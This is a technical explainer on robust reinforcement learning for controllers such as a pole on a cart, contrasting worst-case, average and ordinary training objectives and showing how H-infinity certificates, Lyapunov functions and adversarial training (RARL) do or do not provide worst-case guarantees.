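# Robust reinforcement learning objectives and the guarantees they do not provide

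## What does robust reinforcement learning train for, and what is a certificate?

Robust reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains controllers to keep working when the system they run differs from the one used in training. A controller is a program, such as an autopilot, that repeatedly reads sensors and sends commands to a machine. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the controller by trial and error, mostly in simulation, and the real machine never matches the simulation exactly. Robust methods account for this mismatch by training for the worst case within a stated range of possible machines.

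Robust reinforcement learning has two older sources, H-infinity control and the theory of robust Markov decision processes. H-infinity control is an engineering theory of how far disturbances can upset a linear system. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published on robust Markov decision processes in 2005. In both theories, solving the problem also produces a proof anyone can check of how badly the controller can do, while training a neural network usually produces no such proof.

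### A pole on a cart

A hinge with no motor joins an upright pole to a cart on a track. The controller has to keep the pole from falling and can only push the cart left or right. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for a widely used library of simulated tasks, traces this version of the problem to Barto, Sutton and Anderson.

At each time step, the controller receives an observation of four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. It then takes an action, which is a push on the cart. The cart and pole move to a new state, the controller receives a reward, and the loop repeats. Under the Farama Foundation's rules, the reward is 1 per step, and the run ends when the pole tips past 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

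The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters, and training means adjusting them. The return is the total reward, which for the cart is the number of steps the pole stays up. Some tasks have no natural last step, so the designer discounts future rewards to keep the sum finite, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* sets up pole balancing both with and without discounting.

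The mathematical form of the loop is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. These chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. The transition probabilities are the dynamics of the system, and the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $p$ is

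$$J(\pi,p)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A simulator is a program that computes the next state. For the cart, it takes a few lines of code. The program calculates the accelerations, multiplies them by a short time interval to update the speeds, and uses the speeds in the same way to update the positions. The equations of motion on *Cart Pole*, a page of the Algorithms Books site, divide the push by the combined mass of cart and pole, so someone has to enter the mass before the program can run.

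Now suppose the cart's mass is unknown. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a set of test problems for robust reinforcement learning, lets the cart's mass range from 1 to 11 in the simulator's own units, with a reference value of 9.42. It also varies the pole's mass, but this example keeps that at its reference value of 4.90. When the pole is upright and at rest, a push $F$ accelerates the cart at $F/(m_{\text{cart}}+m_{\text{pole}}/4)$, so the same push accelerates the lightest cart nearly five times as much as the reference cart. A policy trained only on the reference cart is likely to push the lightest one far too hard.

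If the mass could be measured, adding it to the observations would help. The experiments in *Learning When to Act* (2026) leave it out to judge one fixed policy across many masses, as a user would have to do when the mass is unknown. The mass is also left out of the observations in the discussion below.

### Three objectives

An objective is the quantity that training tries to raise. Write $p_0$ for the dynamics at the reference mass, $\mathcal{P}$ for the uncertainty set (all the dynamics that arise from cart masses between 1 and 11), and $\rho$ for a probability distribution over that set. The three objectives are then:

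| Objective | Formula | What counts, for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $\max_\pi\; J(\pi,p_0)$ | Return at the reference mass |
| Domain randomization | $\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\rho}\,[J(\pi,p)]$ | Average return over randomly drawn masses |
| Max-min | $\max_\pi\; \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi,p)$ | Return at whichever mass is worst for that policy |

They can favour three different policies. Take the following invented returns, with only three possible carts, all equally likely:

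| Policy | Light cart | Middle cart | Reference cart | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 250 | 500 | 270 | 60 |
| B | 200 | 480 | 460 | 380 | 200 |
| C | 320 | 330 | 340 | 330 | 320 |

Ordinary training selects policy A, domain randomization selects B, and the max-min objective selects C. C is not a good controller for the reference cart, where it scores 160 steps fewer than A. The max-min objective selects it because its worst-case score, 320 steps, is the highest of the three.

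Domain randomization trains for average return across randomly drawn environments. It is often called a robust method, and it frequently makes policies sturdier in practice, but as Zouitine and colleagues point out, it does not optimize worst-case performance. A good average can hide a complete failure in some environments. For example, suppose the cart's mass is drawn uniformly between 1 and 11, and the pole falls at once on every cart lighter than 1.1. Those carts make up 1% of draws, so the failure lowers average return by at most 5 steps out of 500, while the worst-case return drops to almost nothing.

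The result also depends on the choice of $\rho$. According to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wider distribution covers larger model errors but makes learning harder and may make the policy more cautious. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises engineers to measure what they can first and randomize only around the remaining uncertainty. It also warns that randomization gives no guarantee for arbitrary conditions.

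The max-min objective describes a game in which the designer commits to a policy, and an imagined adversary then picks the dynamics under which that policy performs worst. In one version, the adversary picks a single set of dynamics for the whole run, which suits a constant unknown such as an object's mass. In the other, it picks again at every step after seeing the state and the action, which suits changing disturbances such as gusts of wind.

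The minimum is hard to compute because there are infinitely many masses between 1 and 11, and training visits only some of them. Max-min training searches for a policy with a high worst-case return, but it does not establish what the resulting policy's worst-case return is.

### Dynamics, actions and observations

So far only the cart's mass has been uncertain. Disturbances can also enter elsewhere in the loop, and *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by where they enter.

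- A **dynamics perturbation** changes how the system behaves. The cart is heavier than expected, the track has friction, or a draught catches the pole. The policy reads the correct state and its push arrives intact, but the next state comes from $\tilde p(\cdot \mid s,a)$ instead of $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$.
- An **action perturbation** changes the command on its way to the machine. The policy calls for a push of 10 and a worn motor delivers 8, so the next state comes from $p(\cdot \mid s,\tilde a)$.
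- An **observation perturbation** changes what the policy receives. The pole stands upright, but a faulty sensor reports a tilt of 2 degrees, so the policy chooses its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s)$.

A false observation affects the true state only a step later, when the policy tries to correct a tilt that does not exist and causes a real one. Designers usually limit such errors with a perturbation budget, for example at most 2 degrees on the angle.

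Action and dynamics perturbations overlap. An observer who sees only the commands and the resulting states cannot tell whether the motor is weak or the machine is different, and *Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (2021) mentions that researchers sometimes use disturbed actions as a substitute for unmodelled changes in dynamics. The substitution is imperfect because scaling the push imitates only part of what a lighter cart does. With no push, the pole on the lightest cart starts to fall about twice as fast as on the reference cart, and scaling a zero push cannot reproduce that difference.

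In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend the list to changed rewards, delays in the loop, and changes in the appearance or meaning of what a robot sees. They caution that robustness to one kind of shift does not necessarily extend to another. Calling a policy "robust" therefore means little without specifying the kind and size of the perturbation.

### Certificates

When the pole falls in a simulator, the program resets in a fraction of a second, but a real cart can hit the end of its track. Gu and colleagues list autonomous driving, clinical trials, robotics and semiconductor manufacturing among the fields where mistakes are dangerous or expensive. An operator in these fields often has only one machine, and a good average across many machines doesn't help if that one fails. The operator wants to know how badly the controller can perform before switching it on.

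A certificate answers that question. It is an object, such as a matrix or a function, with three properties.

*It bounds worst-case behaviour from the safe side.* For a return, this means that it proves a number $L$ with

$$L \le \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi,p).$$

If the true worst-case return is 320, a lower bound of 250 is loose but sound, and a lower bound of 350 is false. The return at any tested mass is at least as high as the minimum over all masses. The lowest score in a parameter sweep (a series of tests at many chosen masses) is therefore an *upper* bound on the worst-case return, even with no measurement noise, and testing more masses can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

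A certificate specifies the uncertainty set it covers. A certificate for cart masses from 1 to 11 guarantees nothing about a cart of mass 12 or one with a faulty angle sensor.

Anyone can check a certificate without trusting the process that produced the policy. Computer scientists have developed this idea well. In *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019) recount how an early release of the LEDA software library included a faulty program for deciding whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. The program rejected some networks that can be drawn this way. From about 1995 the developers rebuilt the library so that each program also returned a witness, such as the drawing itself, and a much simpler program checked the witness. A bug in the complicated program then no longer matters much, because a wrong answer would need a false witness that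 the checker also fails to catch. The checker itself has to be right, and Abdulaziz and colleagues report that a later effort to prove the checkers correct exposed a missing test in one of them.

For the cart, a witness for a controller could be an energy-like function $V$ of the four state variables that is zero when the cart rests at the centre with the pole upright, and positive everywhere else. Suppose that all the starting positions satisfy $V\le c$, and that every state with $V\le c$ has the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. Suppose also that, under the controller's policy, $V$ never increases from any of these states for any mass between 1 and 11. Then $V$ never exceeds $c$, the pole never falls, and the return is 500 on every cart in the set, even if the mass changes within that range during the run.

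Checking this requires $V$, the policy and the equations of motion, but not the training records. $V$ is a Lyapunov function, the best known of the certificate functions that Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) survey in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*. They note that one can look for a certificate for a controller that already exists. For a linear system with a stable controller, $V$ takes the form $x^\top P x$, and standard software computes the matrix $P$. H-infinity control also produces its certificates as matrices. For a neural network controlling a nonlinear machine, there is no general, scalable method for finding a certificate.

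A long record of successful tests is the most common of several things that resemble a certificate but fall short of one. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, distinguish falsification, the search for a run that fails, from verification, which aims at a proof over all runs. A search that finds no failure proves nothing about the runs it did not try. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) observe in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* that testing is generally the only check available for policies trained with standard algorithms, because those algorithms include no formal way to establish that a policy reaches its goal.

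A Lyapunov function can itself be learned. In one example, Dawson and colleagues train a network to serve as $V$ for a pendulum and penalize violations of the conditions at 10,000 sampled states. They stress that even if no sampled state violated the conditions, the evidence would be only statistical, because the conditions must also hold at all the states in between. Until someone verifies that they do, $V$ is only a candidate Lyapunov function.

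A valid proof can also cover too little. Existing tools can sometimes prove that a network will push right for every angle reading within half a degree of some value, but that proof covers only a single decision. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) warn that a policy can pass such a check at every time step and still fail over a long run because small errors compound.

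Finally, there are proofs that an algorithm converges. Robust value iteration, a method for robust Markov decision processes, estimates the worst-case return from each state and repeatedly updates all the estimates, each time assuming the least favourable dynamics. Zouitine and colleagues explain that, under suitable assumptions about the uncertainty set, the estimates converge to the best achievable worst-case values. The theorem describes the limit of exact updates over every state. If a designer replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and stops after five million steps, the theorem gives no lower bound on the resulting policy's return.

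## How does linear H-infinity control turn a worst-case objective into a certificate?

In linear H-infinity control, the calculation that finds the policy also produces the certificate, and for a very small system a reader can check it by hand. The theory applies to linear systems

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action and $w$ is a disturbance that the policy can't see coming. Control engineers usually count costs instead of rewards. The return is then minus the total cost, and the max-min objective becomes a min-max objective.

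### A system with a single number as its state

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use an example in which every quantity is a single number. With $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$ and $C=-0.15$, the system is

$$x_{t+1}=2.7\,x_t-0.45\,u_t-0.15\,w_t.$$

Without control or disturbances, $x$ grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step. The policy is $u=-Kx$, so training chooses a single number, $K$. Substituting the policy into the system gives $x_{t+1}=a\,x_t-0.15\,w_t$ with $a=2.7+0.45K$. Without disturbances, the state decays to zero whenever $a$ lies between $-1$ and $1$; for example, $K=-4.6$ gives $a=0.63$, so any deviation shrinks by 37% per step.

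Stability says nothing about how strongly a disturbance shakes the system, which is what the H-infinity norm measures. Let $z$ stand for what the designer wants to keep small, here both the state and the effort, so that $\lVert z_t\rVert^2=x_t^2+u_t^2=(1+K^2)x_t^2$. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squares over time. The textbook *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) defines the H-infinity norm as the largest ratio of output size to input size, where size is the square root of energy and the system starts at rest:

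$$\lVert T_K\rVert_\infty=\sup_{w\neq 0}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t \lVert z_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}}.$$

The supremum runs over all disturbance sequences of finite energy, but for a linear system it equals the largest response to a steady oscillation, so a search over frequencies is enough. In the one-number system the worst frequency is easy to see. If $a$ is positive, a constant push is worst, because each push adds to what remains of the last one. If $a$ is negative, the state flips sign at every step, and a push that alternates in sign is worst. In both cases the effects add up to

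$$\lVert T_K\rVert_\infty=\frac{0.15\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1-|a|}.$$

A policy's gain is the factor by which it can amplify a disturbance. For $K=-4.6$ the gain is $0.15\times4.707/0.37=1.91$. For $K=-6.6$, where $a=-0.27$, it is $0.15\times6.675/0.73=1.37$.

### The game and its solution

The worst-case objective is a game in which the policy tries to lower a cost and an adversary chooses $w$ to raise it:

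$$\min_u\;\sup_w\;\sum_t\left(x_t^\top Q x_t+u_t^\top R_u u_t-w_t^\top R_w w_t\right).$$

The last term penalizes the adversary for disturbance energy. In the example, $Q=R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736=1.44^2$. When the system starts at rest, the adversary can therefore make the objective positive only if the policy amplifies some disturbance by a factor of more than 1.44.

The policy $K=-4.6$ keeps the undisturbed system stable, but its worst-case cost is infinite. Under a constant push of 1, the state settles at $-0.405$, where the cost $x^2+u^2$ is 3.64 per step and the adversary's penalty is 2.07. The adversary therefore gains 1.57 per step for as long as it keeps pushing. Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarial training started from this policy makes the system unstable.

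To solve the game, suppose that when both sides play their best from state $x$ onwards, the total is $Px^2$ for some number $P$. The total from now on must equal this step's cost plus the total from the next state:

$$Px^2=\min_u\max_w\left\{x^2+u^2-2.0736\,w^2+P\,(2.7x-0.45u-0.15w)^2\right\}.$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $u$ and $w$ to zero, and substituting the results back, leaves an equation in $P$ alone, known as a Riccati equation:

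$$P=1+\frac{7.29\,P}{1+0.1916\,P}.$$

Starting from $P=0$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives 1, 7.1, 22.9, 32.0 and 33.7. These are the values of $P$ for games of one to five steps, and the sequence converges to 33.97. The corresponding policy is $K=-5.4957$, and the adversary's best reply is $w=-0.8834\,x$. The pair is a saddle point, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. The policy's gain is 1.08.

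A solution may not exist. The maximum over $w$ is finite only if the penalty on a disturbance exceeds the cost it adds through the next state, which here means $0.0225P<2.0736$. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, prove more generally that, in a closely related game with random noise, some policy achieves a finite worst-case cost if and only if the Riccati equation has a solution below a limit set by the penalty. In the one-number system, the lowest gain any $K$ can reach is 0.91, at $K=-6$, so no policy could meet a gain limit below 0.91.

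### One inequality for every disturbance

So far the number 33.97 is only the output of a calculation. It becomes a proof through an idea from Willems (1972), in *Dissipative dynamical systems part I*. Treat $V(x)=x^\top P x$ as energy stored in the system, and suppose that at every step

$$V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)\;\le\;w_t^\top R_w w_t-\lVert z_t\rVert^2 .$$

This is the dissipation inequality. *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates* (van Waarde, Coulson and Padoan, 2026) explains it as the requirement that a system cannot create energy, so its stored energy cannot grow by more than the energy supplied from outside. Here the net supply is the weighted disturbance energy minus the cost.

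Now add the inequality up from step 0 to step $T$. The stored energy cancels between neighbouring steps, leaving only the first and last values. Since $V$ is never negative,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\lVert z_t\rVert^2\;\le\;x_0^\top P x_0+\sum_{t=0}^{T}w_t^\top R_w w_t .$$

This bounds the total cost for every disturbance sequence and every run length. The bound holds whether $w$ is random, reacts to the state, or was planned in advance by an opponent, because the one-step inequality holds for every pair of state and disturbance.

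Infinitely many pairs $(x,w)$ remain to be checked, and linearity is what makes this possible. With a linear system, a linear policy and a quadratic $V$, every term of the inequality is quadratic in $x$ and $w$. Collecting the terms gives a single condition on a matrix,

$$M(P,K)=\begin{bmatrix}Q+K^\top R_uK+A_K^\top PA_K-P & A_K^\top PC\\ C^\top PA_K & C^\top PC-R_w\end{bmatrix}\prec 0,\qquad A_K=A-BK,$$

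where $\prec 0$ means that the quadratic form is negative in every direction except at zero. A computer tests this by calculating the eigenvalues of one matrix. For a fixed policy, $M$ is also linear in $P$, so Zhang and colleagues point out that a semidefinite program, a standard kind of convex optimization, can search for $P$.

By the version of the bounded real lemma that Zhang and colleagues use, a positive definite $P$ with $M(P,K)\prec0$ exists if and only if the policy is stable and its gain is below the limit that $R_w$ sets. Adding up the dissipation inequality proves one direction. For the converse, let $V(x)$ be the most the adversary can extract starting from $x$. If the gain is below the limit, $V(x)$ is finite, and for a linear system it is a quadratic function of $x$, which supplies the required $P$. So if no such $P$ exists for a stable policy, some disturbance reaches or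 exceeds the limit, or disturbances can come arbitrarily close to it.

### Checking the certificate by hand

Take $K=-6.6$, for which $1+K^2=44.56$ and $a=-0.27$, and propose $P=60$. The dissipation inequality requires the following expression never to be positive:

$$60\,(-0.27x-0.15w)^2-60x^2+44.56x^2-2.0736w^2 .$$

Multiplying out gives $-11.066x^2+4.86xw-0.7236w^2$, and completing the square turns this into

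$$-11.066\,(x-0.2196\,w)^2-0.190\,w^2 .$$

Both terms are zero or negative whatever $x$ and $w$ are, so $P=60$ is a certificate. It proves that

$$\sum_t (x_t^2+u_t^2)\;\le\;60\,x_0^2+2.0736\sum_t w_t^2 ,$$

and the return is at least minus the right-hand side. The same certificate limits how far the state can stray, because $60x_t^2$ can never exceed that right-hand side. A disturbance with total energy 1, starting from rest, cannot push $x$ beyond 0.186.

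Every $P$ between 54.2 and 75.8 passes for this policy, and the lower end of the range gives the tightest bound on the cost.

For $K=-4.6$ the search has to fail. A two-by-two matrix is negative definite only if its top-left entry is negative and its determinant is positive. Here the determinant works out as

$$-0.0225P^2+1.749P-45.95 .$$

Its largest value, at $P\approx38.9$, is about $-11.95$. It is never positive, so no certificate exists at this disturbance price.

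Repeating the calculation for other policies shows what the certificate adds to an ordinary test. All costs in the table are for trajectories that start at $x_0=1$. The last column gives the maximum, over the adversary's disturbances, of the cost minus the penalty on those disturbances, which is also the tightest bound a certificate can prove.

| Policy $K$ | Factor $a$ | Gain | Undisturbed cost | Worst net cost |
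|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.60 | 0.63 | 1.91 | 36.7 | unbounded |
| −5.20 | 0.36 | 1.24 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| −5.50 (the game's solution) | 0.23 | 1.08 | 32.9 | 34.0 |
| −6.00 | 0 | 0.91 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| −6.60 | −0.27 | 1.37 | 48.1 | 54.1 |

The gain $K=-6.6$ has a certificate, but no certificate is possible for $K=-4.6$. Someone who tested only undisturbed runs would still prefer $K=-4.6$, because its cost in those runs is about a quarter lower.

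The policy $K=-5.20$, which is the best one when there is no adversary, also passes the test, so the certificate doesn't depend on having trained for the worst case. The max-min objective finds the policy with the best worst-case net cost, but the linear structure makes the proof available for that policy or any other linear one. In this example, the game's solution does only about 2% worse than $K=-5.20$ in undisturbed runs, but Lee and colleagues write that H-infinity methods often reduce ordinary performance drastically.

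### From disturbances to model errors

The proof concerns the model, so it holds for the real machine only if 2.7, −0.45 and −0.15 are correct. Collecting data instead of writing down a model doesn't avoid the need for an accurate model. Van Waarde and colleagues found that measured inputs and outputs alone can prove a gain bound for a linear system only if the data are rich enough to identify the system uniquely.

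The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, gives some protection against a wrong model by treating the model's error as a disturbance. Suppose the true coefficients are $A+C\delta_1$ and $B+C\delta_2$. The true system then behaves exactly like the model with the disturbance $w=\delta_1x+\delta_2u$. This disturbance is never larger than $\delta$ times $z$, where $\delta=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2}$. Putting this into the cost bound for $K=-6.6$ gives

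$$\sum_t \lVert z_t\rVert^2\;\le\;60\,x_0^2+2.0736\,\delta^2\sum_t \lVert z_t\rVert^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_t \lVert z_t\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{60\,x_0^2}{1-2.0736\,\delta^2}.$$

The bound is finite when $\delta<1/1.44=0.694$. In general, the theorem guarantees stability whenever the gain of the policy's loop times the gain of the error is below 1. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) states it for any stable error system connected from $z$ back to $w$, including errors with memory, such as a neglected delay.

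In the example, the permitted error in the coefficients is $0.694 \times 0.15 \approx 0.104$. The pair $(A,B)$ may be wrong by up to this Euclidean distance, and the error may change from step to step, so the certificate covers a whole uncertainty set of dynamics. The cost bound is also reasonably tight. With $\delta=0.5$, the bound from $x_0=1$ is 124.6, while the worst constant error of that size produces a cost of 109.7.

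How conservative the theorem is depends on which errors can occur. Suppose the designer knows $B$ exactly but not $A$. With $K=-6.6$ and $P=60$, the certificate covers values of $A$ from 2.60 to 2.80. The true system is stable for every constant $A$ strictly between 1.97 and 3.97, a range nearly ten times as wide.

The theorem is even more misleading for $K=-4.6$, which has no certificate at this limit. If only $A$ is uncertain, this policy is stable for any constant $A$ between 1.07 and 3.07, so it tolerates much larger errors in $A$ than the 0.104 the test requires. If $B$ may be wrong too, the test correctly rejects the policy, because changing $B$ from −0.45 to −0.346 makes the state grow by about 11% per step.

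These results are consistent, because the theorem is exact for the set of errors it assumes. Shukla and Bamieh (2024), in *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems*, state that a system with one input and one output is stable under every error up to a given size if and only if its norm is below the reciprocal of that size. They also describe how to construct an error that causes instability when the condition fails, such as a delay tuned to the worst frequency. The power-systems paper *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources* (2025) notes that the test is conservative for one known system but exact for the set of all systems within the bound. The test becomes conservative when the designer's set includes errors that can't occur.

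A designer can often describe the set of possible errors more precisely. If only $A$ is uncertain, the error depends on the state and not on the action, so only the gain from $w$ to $x$ matters. For $K=-6.6$ that gain is $0.15/0.73=0.205$, and the tolerated error in $A$ rises from about 0.1 to 0.73. This matches the true limit on the lower side. The method still cannot certify errors up to the upper limit of 1.27, because a bound on the error's size is the same in both directions.

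### When the system is not linear

The dissipation inequality makes sense for any system, with any function $V$ in place of $x^\top Px$. van der Schaft (1992), in *L2-gain analysis of nonlinear systems and nonlinear state feedback H∞ control*, used this approach to build a nonlinear counterpart of the theory. In continuous time, with dynamics $\dot x=f(x,u,w)$ and a gain limit of $\gamma$, the condition is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality:

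$$\min_u\max_w\left\{\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u,w)+\lVert z(x,u)\rVert^2-\gamma^2\lVert w\rVert^2\right\}\le 0\quad\text{for every state }x .$$

The first term is the rate at which the stored energy changes, so the expression in braces is the dissipation inequality with everything moved to one side. Checking a given policy $\pi$ means setting $u=\pi(x)$ and dropping the minimum. If the disturbance enters the dynamics through a term $c(x)w$, the maximum over $w$ contributes $\lVert c(x)^\top\nabla V(x)\rVert^2/(4\gamma^2)$, and the condition then depends only on the state.

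The hard part is showing that the inequality holds at every state. In the linear case, doubling $x$ and $w$ multiplies every term by four, so if the inequality holds near the origin, it holds everywhere. A nonlinear system has no such scaling rule, so the inequality may hold in one region and fail in another.

A limit on the motor is enough to show this. If $K=-6.6$ and $P=60$ stay the same but the motor can't push harder than 10, nothing changes near the origin. The dissipation inequality, checked in its step-by-step form, still holds up to $|x|=1.99$ but fails just beyond. Past $|x|=2.65$, the motor is too weak to keep the state from diverging, even without a disturbance. The certificate is still useful, but only locally. From rest, the state stays within 1.99 as long as the total disturbance energy is below about 114. Tests that start near zero with small disturbances would not reveal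 the limit.

This limited policy is a tiny neural network, because two ReLUs are enough to clip a signal at $\pm10$. A ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A trained policy may contain thousands of ReLUs, and each can add a boundary where the formula for the action changes.

A proof has to bound the expression over whole regions, not only at sampled states. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) does this for a related decrease condition by dividing the state space into rectangles. It expands the dynamics around each rectangle's midpoint and bounds the network's output separately, because the kinks in a ReLU network rule out a direct expansion. The number of rectangles limits this method. Dividing each axis into 100 parts gives 100 million rectangles for the cart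 and pole, which has four state variables, and $10^{24}$ for a robot with twelve.

An approximate solution to the inequality can be good enough if its error is bounded. *Optimal H∞ control based on stable manifold of discounted Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation* (2024) proves that, when the error is small enough, a controller built from an approximate solution has a gain of at most $\gamma$ plus a term of the order of the error. Neural network training normally measures the error only at sampled states, which does not provide this bound.

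Korda (2021) proves in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* that no algorithm can decide, for every linear system with a ReLU policy, whether the state returns to zero from all starting points. No search for certificates can therefore be complete for these policies in the way the bounded real lemma is for linear ones. When a search fails, the policy may be unsafe, or the search may just have been too narrow. This is partly why some researchers train policies to satisfy a certificate's conditions from the start.

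The theorem is about the worst instance, and Korda got much better results on random linear systems with ReLU policies. Korda used semidefinite programs to search for a certificate of stability and found one for every stable instance, up to the solver's rounding error. With ten state variables, solving took 1.2 seconds for a network of 100 neurons and 59 seconds for one of 500. With 50 state variables and 100 neurons, setting up the problem alone took more than two hours.

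## How is a policy trained against an adversary?

In a linear game, researchers can use algebra to find both the best policy and the adversary's best reply. They can rarely do this for nonlinear systems, so they train both sides by trial and error in a simulator. One program learns to control the machine, while another learns to disturb it and receives the opposite reward. After training, the designer keeps the policy and usually discards the adversary.

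### The H-infinity game as a learning problem

Morimoto and Doya brought the H-infinity game into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published as a conference paper in 2000 and a journal article in 2005. They began with actor-critic learning, which uses two programs. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return still to come from each state. After every step, the critic compares its estimate with what happened. If the outcome was better than the estimate, the actor shifts towards the action it just tried.

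Morimoto and Doya added a third program, the disturber, which chooses a disturbance $w$. They also changed the reward to

$$q(t)=r(x(t),u(t))+\eta^2\lVert w(t)\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ plays the part of the gain limit. The extra term compensates the actor for withstanding a disturbance and charges the disturber the same amount. It is the energy penalty from the linear game, with the sign reversed because this game counts rewards instead of costs. The actor and the disturber both add random noise to their outputs and learn from the same surprise. When the surprise is positive, the actor moves towards the noise it tried and the disturber moves away from its own.

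The first test was a pendulum near its upright position, where a linear model is accurate and the Riccati equation gives the correct solution. Learning started from a controller that already stabilized the pendulum. The learned matrix $P$ converged to the Riccati solution, and the actor and disturber came close to the corresponding linear policies.

In this linear case, the learned $P$ is not quite a certificate. Because Morimoto and Doya discount future rewards, $P$ solves a slightly different Riccati equation, and under the worst disturbance it violates the undiscounted dissipation inequality by an amount proportional to $x^\top Px$. But the policy is linear, so anyone with the model can search for another $P$ and find out whether a certificate exists.

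The second test required the controller to swing the pendulum up from below, which is a nonlinear task. Both the robust controller and an ordinary one learned to do this with a 1 kg pendulum and a friction coefficient of 0.01, and the ordinary one needed fewer swings. With a 3 kg pendulum and a coefficient of 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded and the ordinary one failed. This is encouraging, but it is evidence from only one altered pendulum. Training produced only a policy and an approximate value function, and nothing in the procedure shows that this function satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality at every state.

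### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended the game to neural networks and simulated robots that run, hop and swim. Like the small-gain theorem, its method, RARL, treats model errors as disturbances, here extra forces on the robot's body. The designer doesn't have to list every parameter that might be wrong, but does have to choose where the adversary may push and how hard.

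At each time step, the policy and the adversary both observe the state and act at once. The policy commands the motors and the adversary applies forces to chosen parts of the body. The policy receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Give both networks random initial parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Simulate a batch of runs with both sides acting, and update the policy to raise its return. Repeat this for a set number of updates.
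3. Freeze the policy. Simulate new batches, and update the adversary to lower the policy's return. Repeat this for a set number of updates.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Pinto and colleagues keep updating the adversary because a policy could overfit to a fixed adversary. They train both the policy and the adversary with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update.

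In RARL, the designer limits the adversary's force instead of penalizing its disturbance energy, and this limit sets the difficulty. With a limit of zero, RARL becomes ordinary training. A higher limit lets the adversary make the robot's runs worse. If the limit is too high, learning becomes unstable, and in the extreme case the adversary can always prevent the policy from doing the task.

A force limit is hard to translate into an uncertainty set because the force needed to reproduce the effect of a model error grows with the motion. In the one-number system of the previous section, an error of 0.1 in $A$ has the same effect as the disturbance $w=0.67x$. An adversary with a limit of 1 on $w$ can reproduce that effect only while $|x|$ is below 1.5. Even if a policy withstands every disturbance within the limit, that would not show that it tolerates the model error at larger $|x|$.

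The adversaries found sensible attacks. On the pole and cart, when the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further the way it was leaning. When the cart moved fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to stay under the pole and risked running out of track. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, since the cart could have slowed down.

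Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with TRPO trained without an adversary on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, for 100 iterations on the pole and cart and 500 on the other tasks. The table gives the average return of the best policy from each method, tested without any disturbance.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Best baseline policy | Best RARL policy |
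|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole and cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three-link swimmer) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopper) | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

The best RARL policy scored 7% higher on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, but slightly lower on Swimmer and Hopper. Both methods scored 1000 on InvertedPendulum. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL scored higher on all four of the harder tasks. Its results on Hopper also varied much less between runs, so the benefit there was more reliable training, which matters less to an engineer who can train many policies and keep the best.

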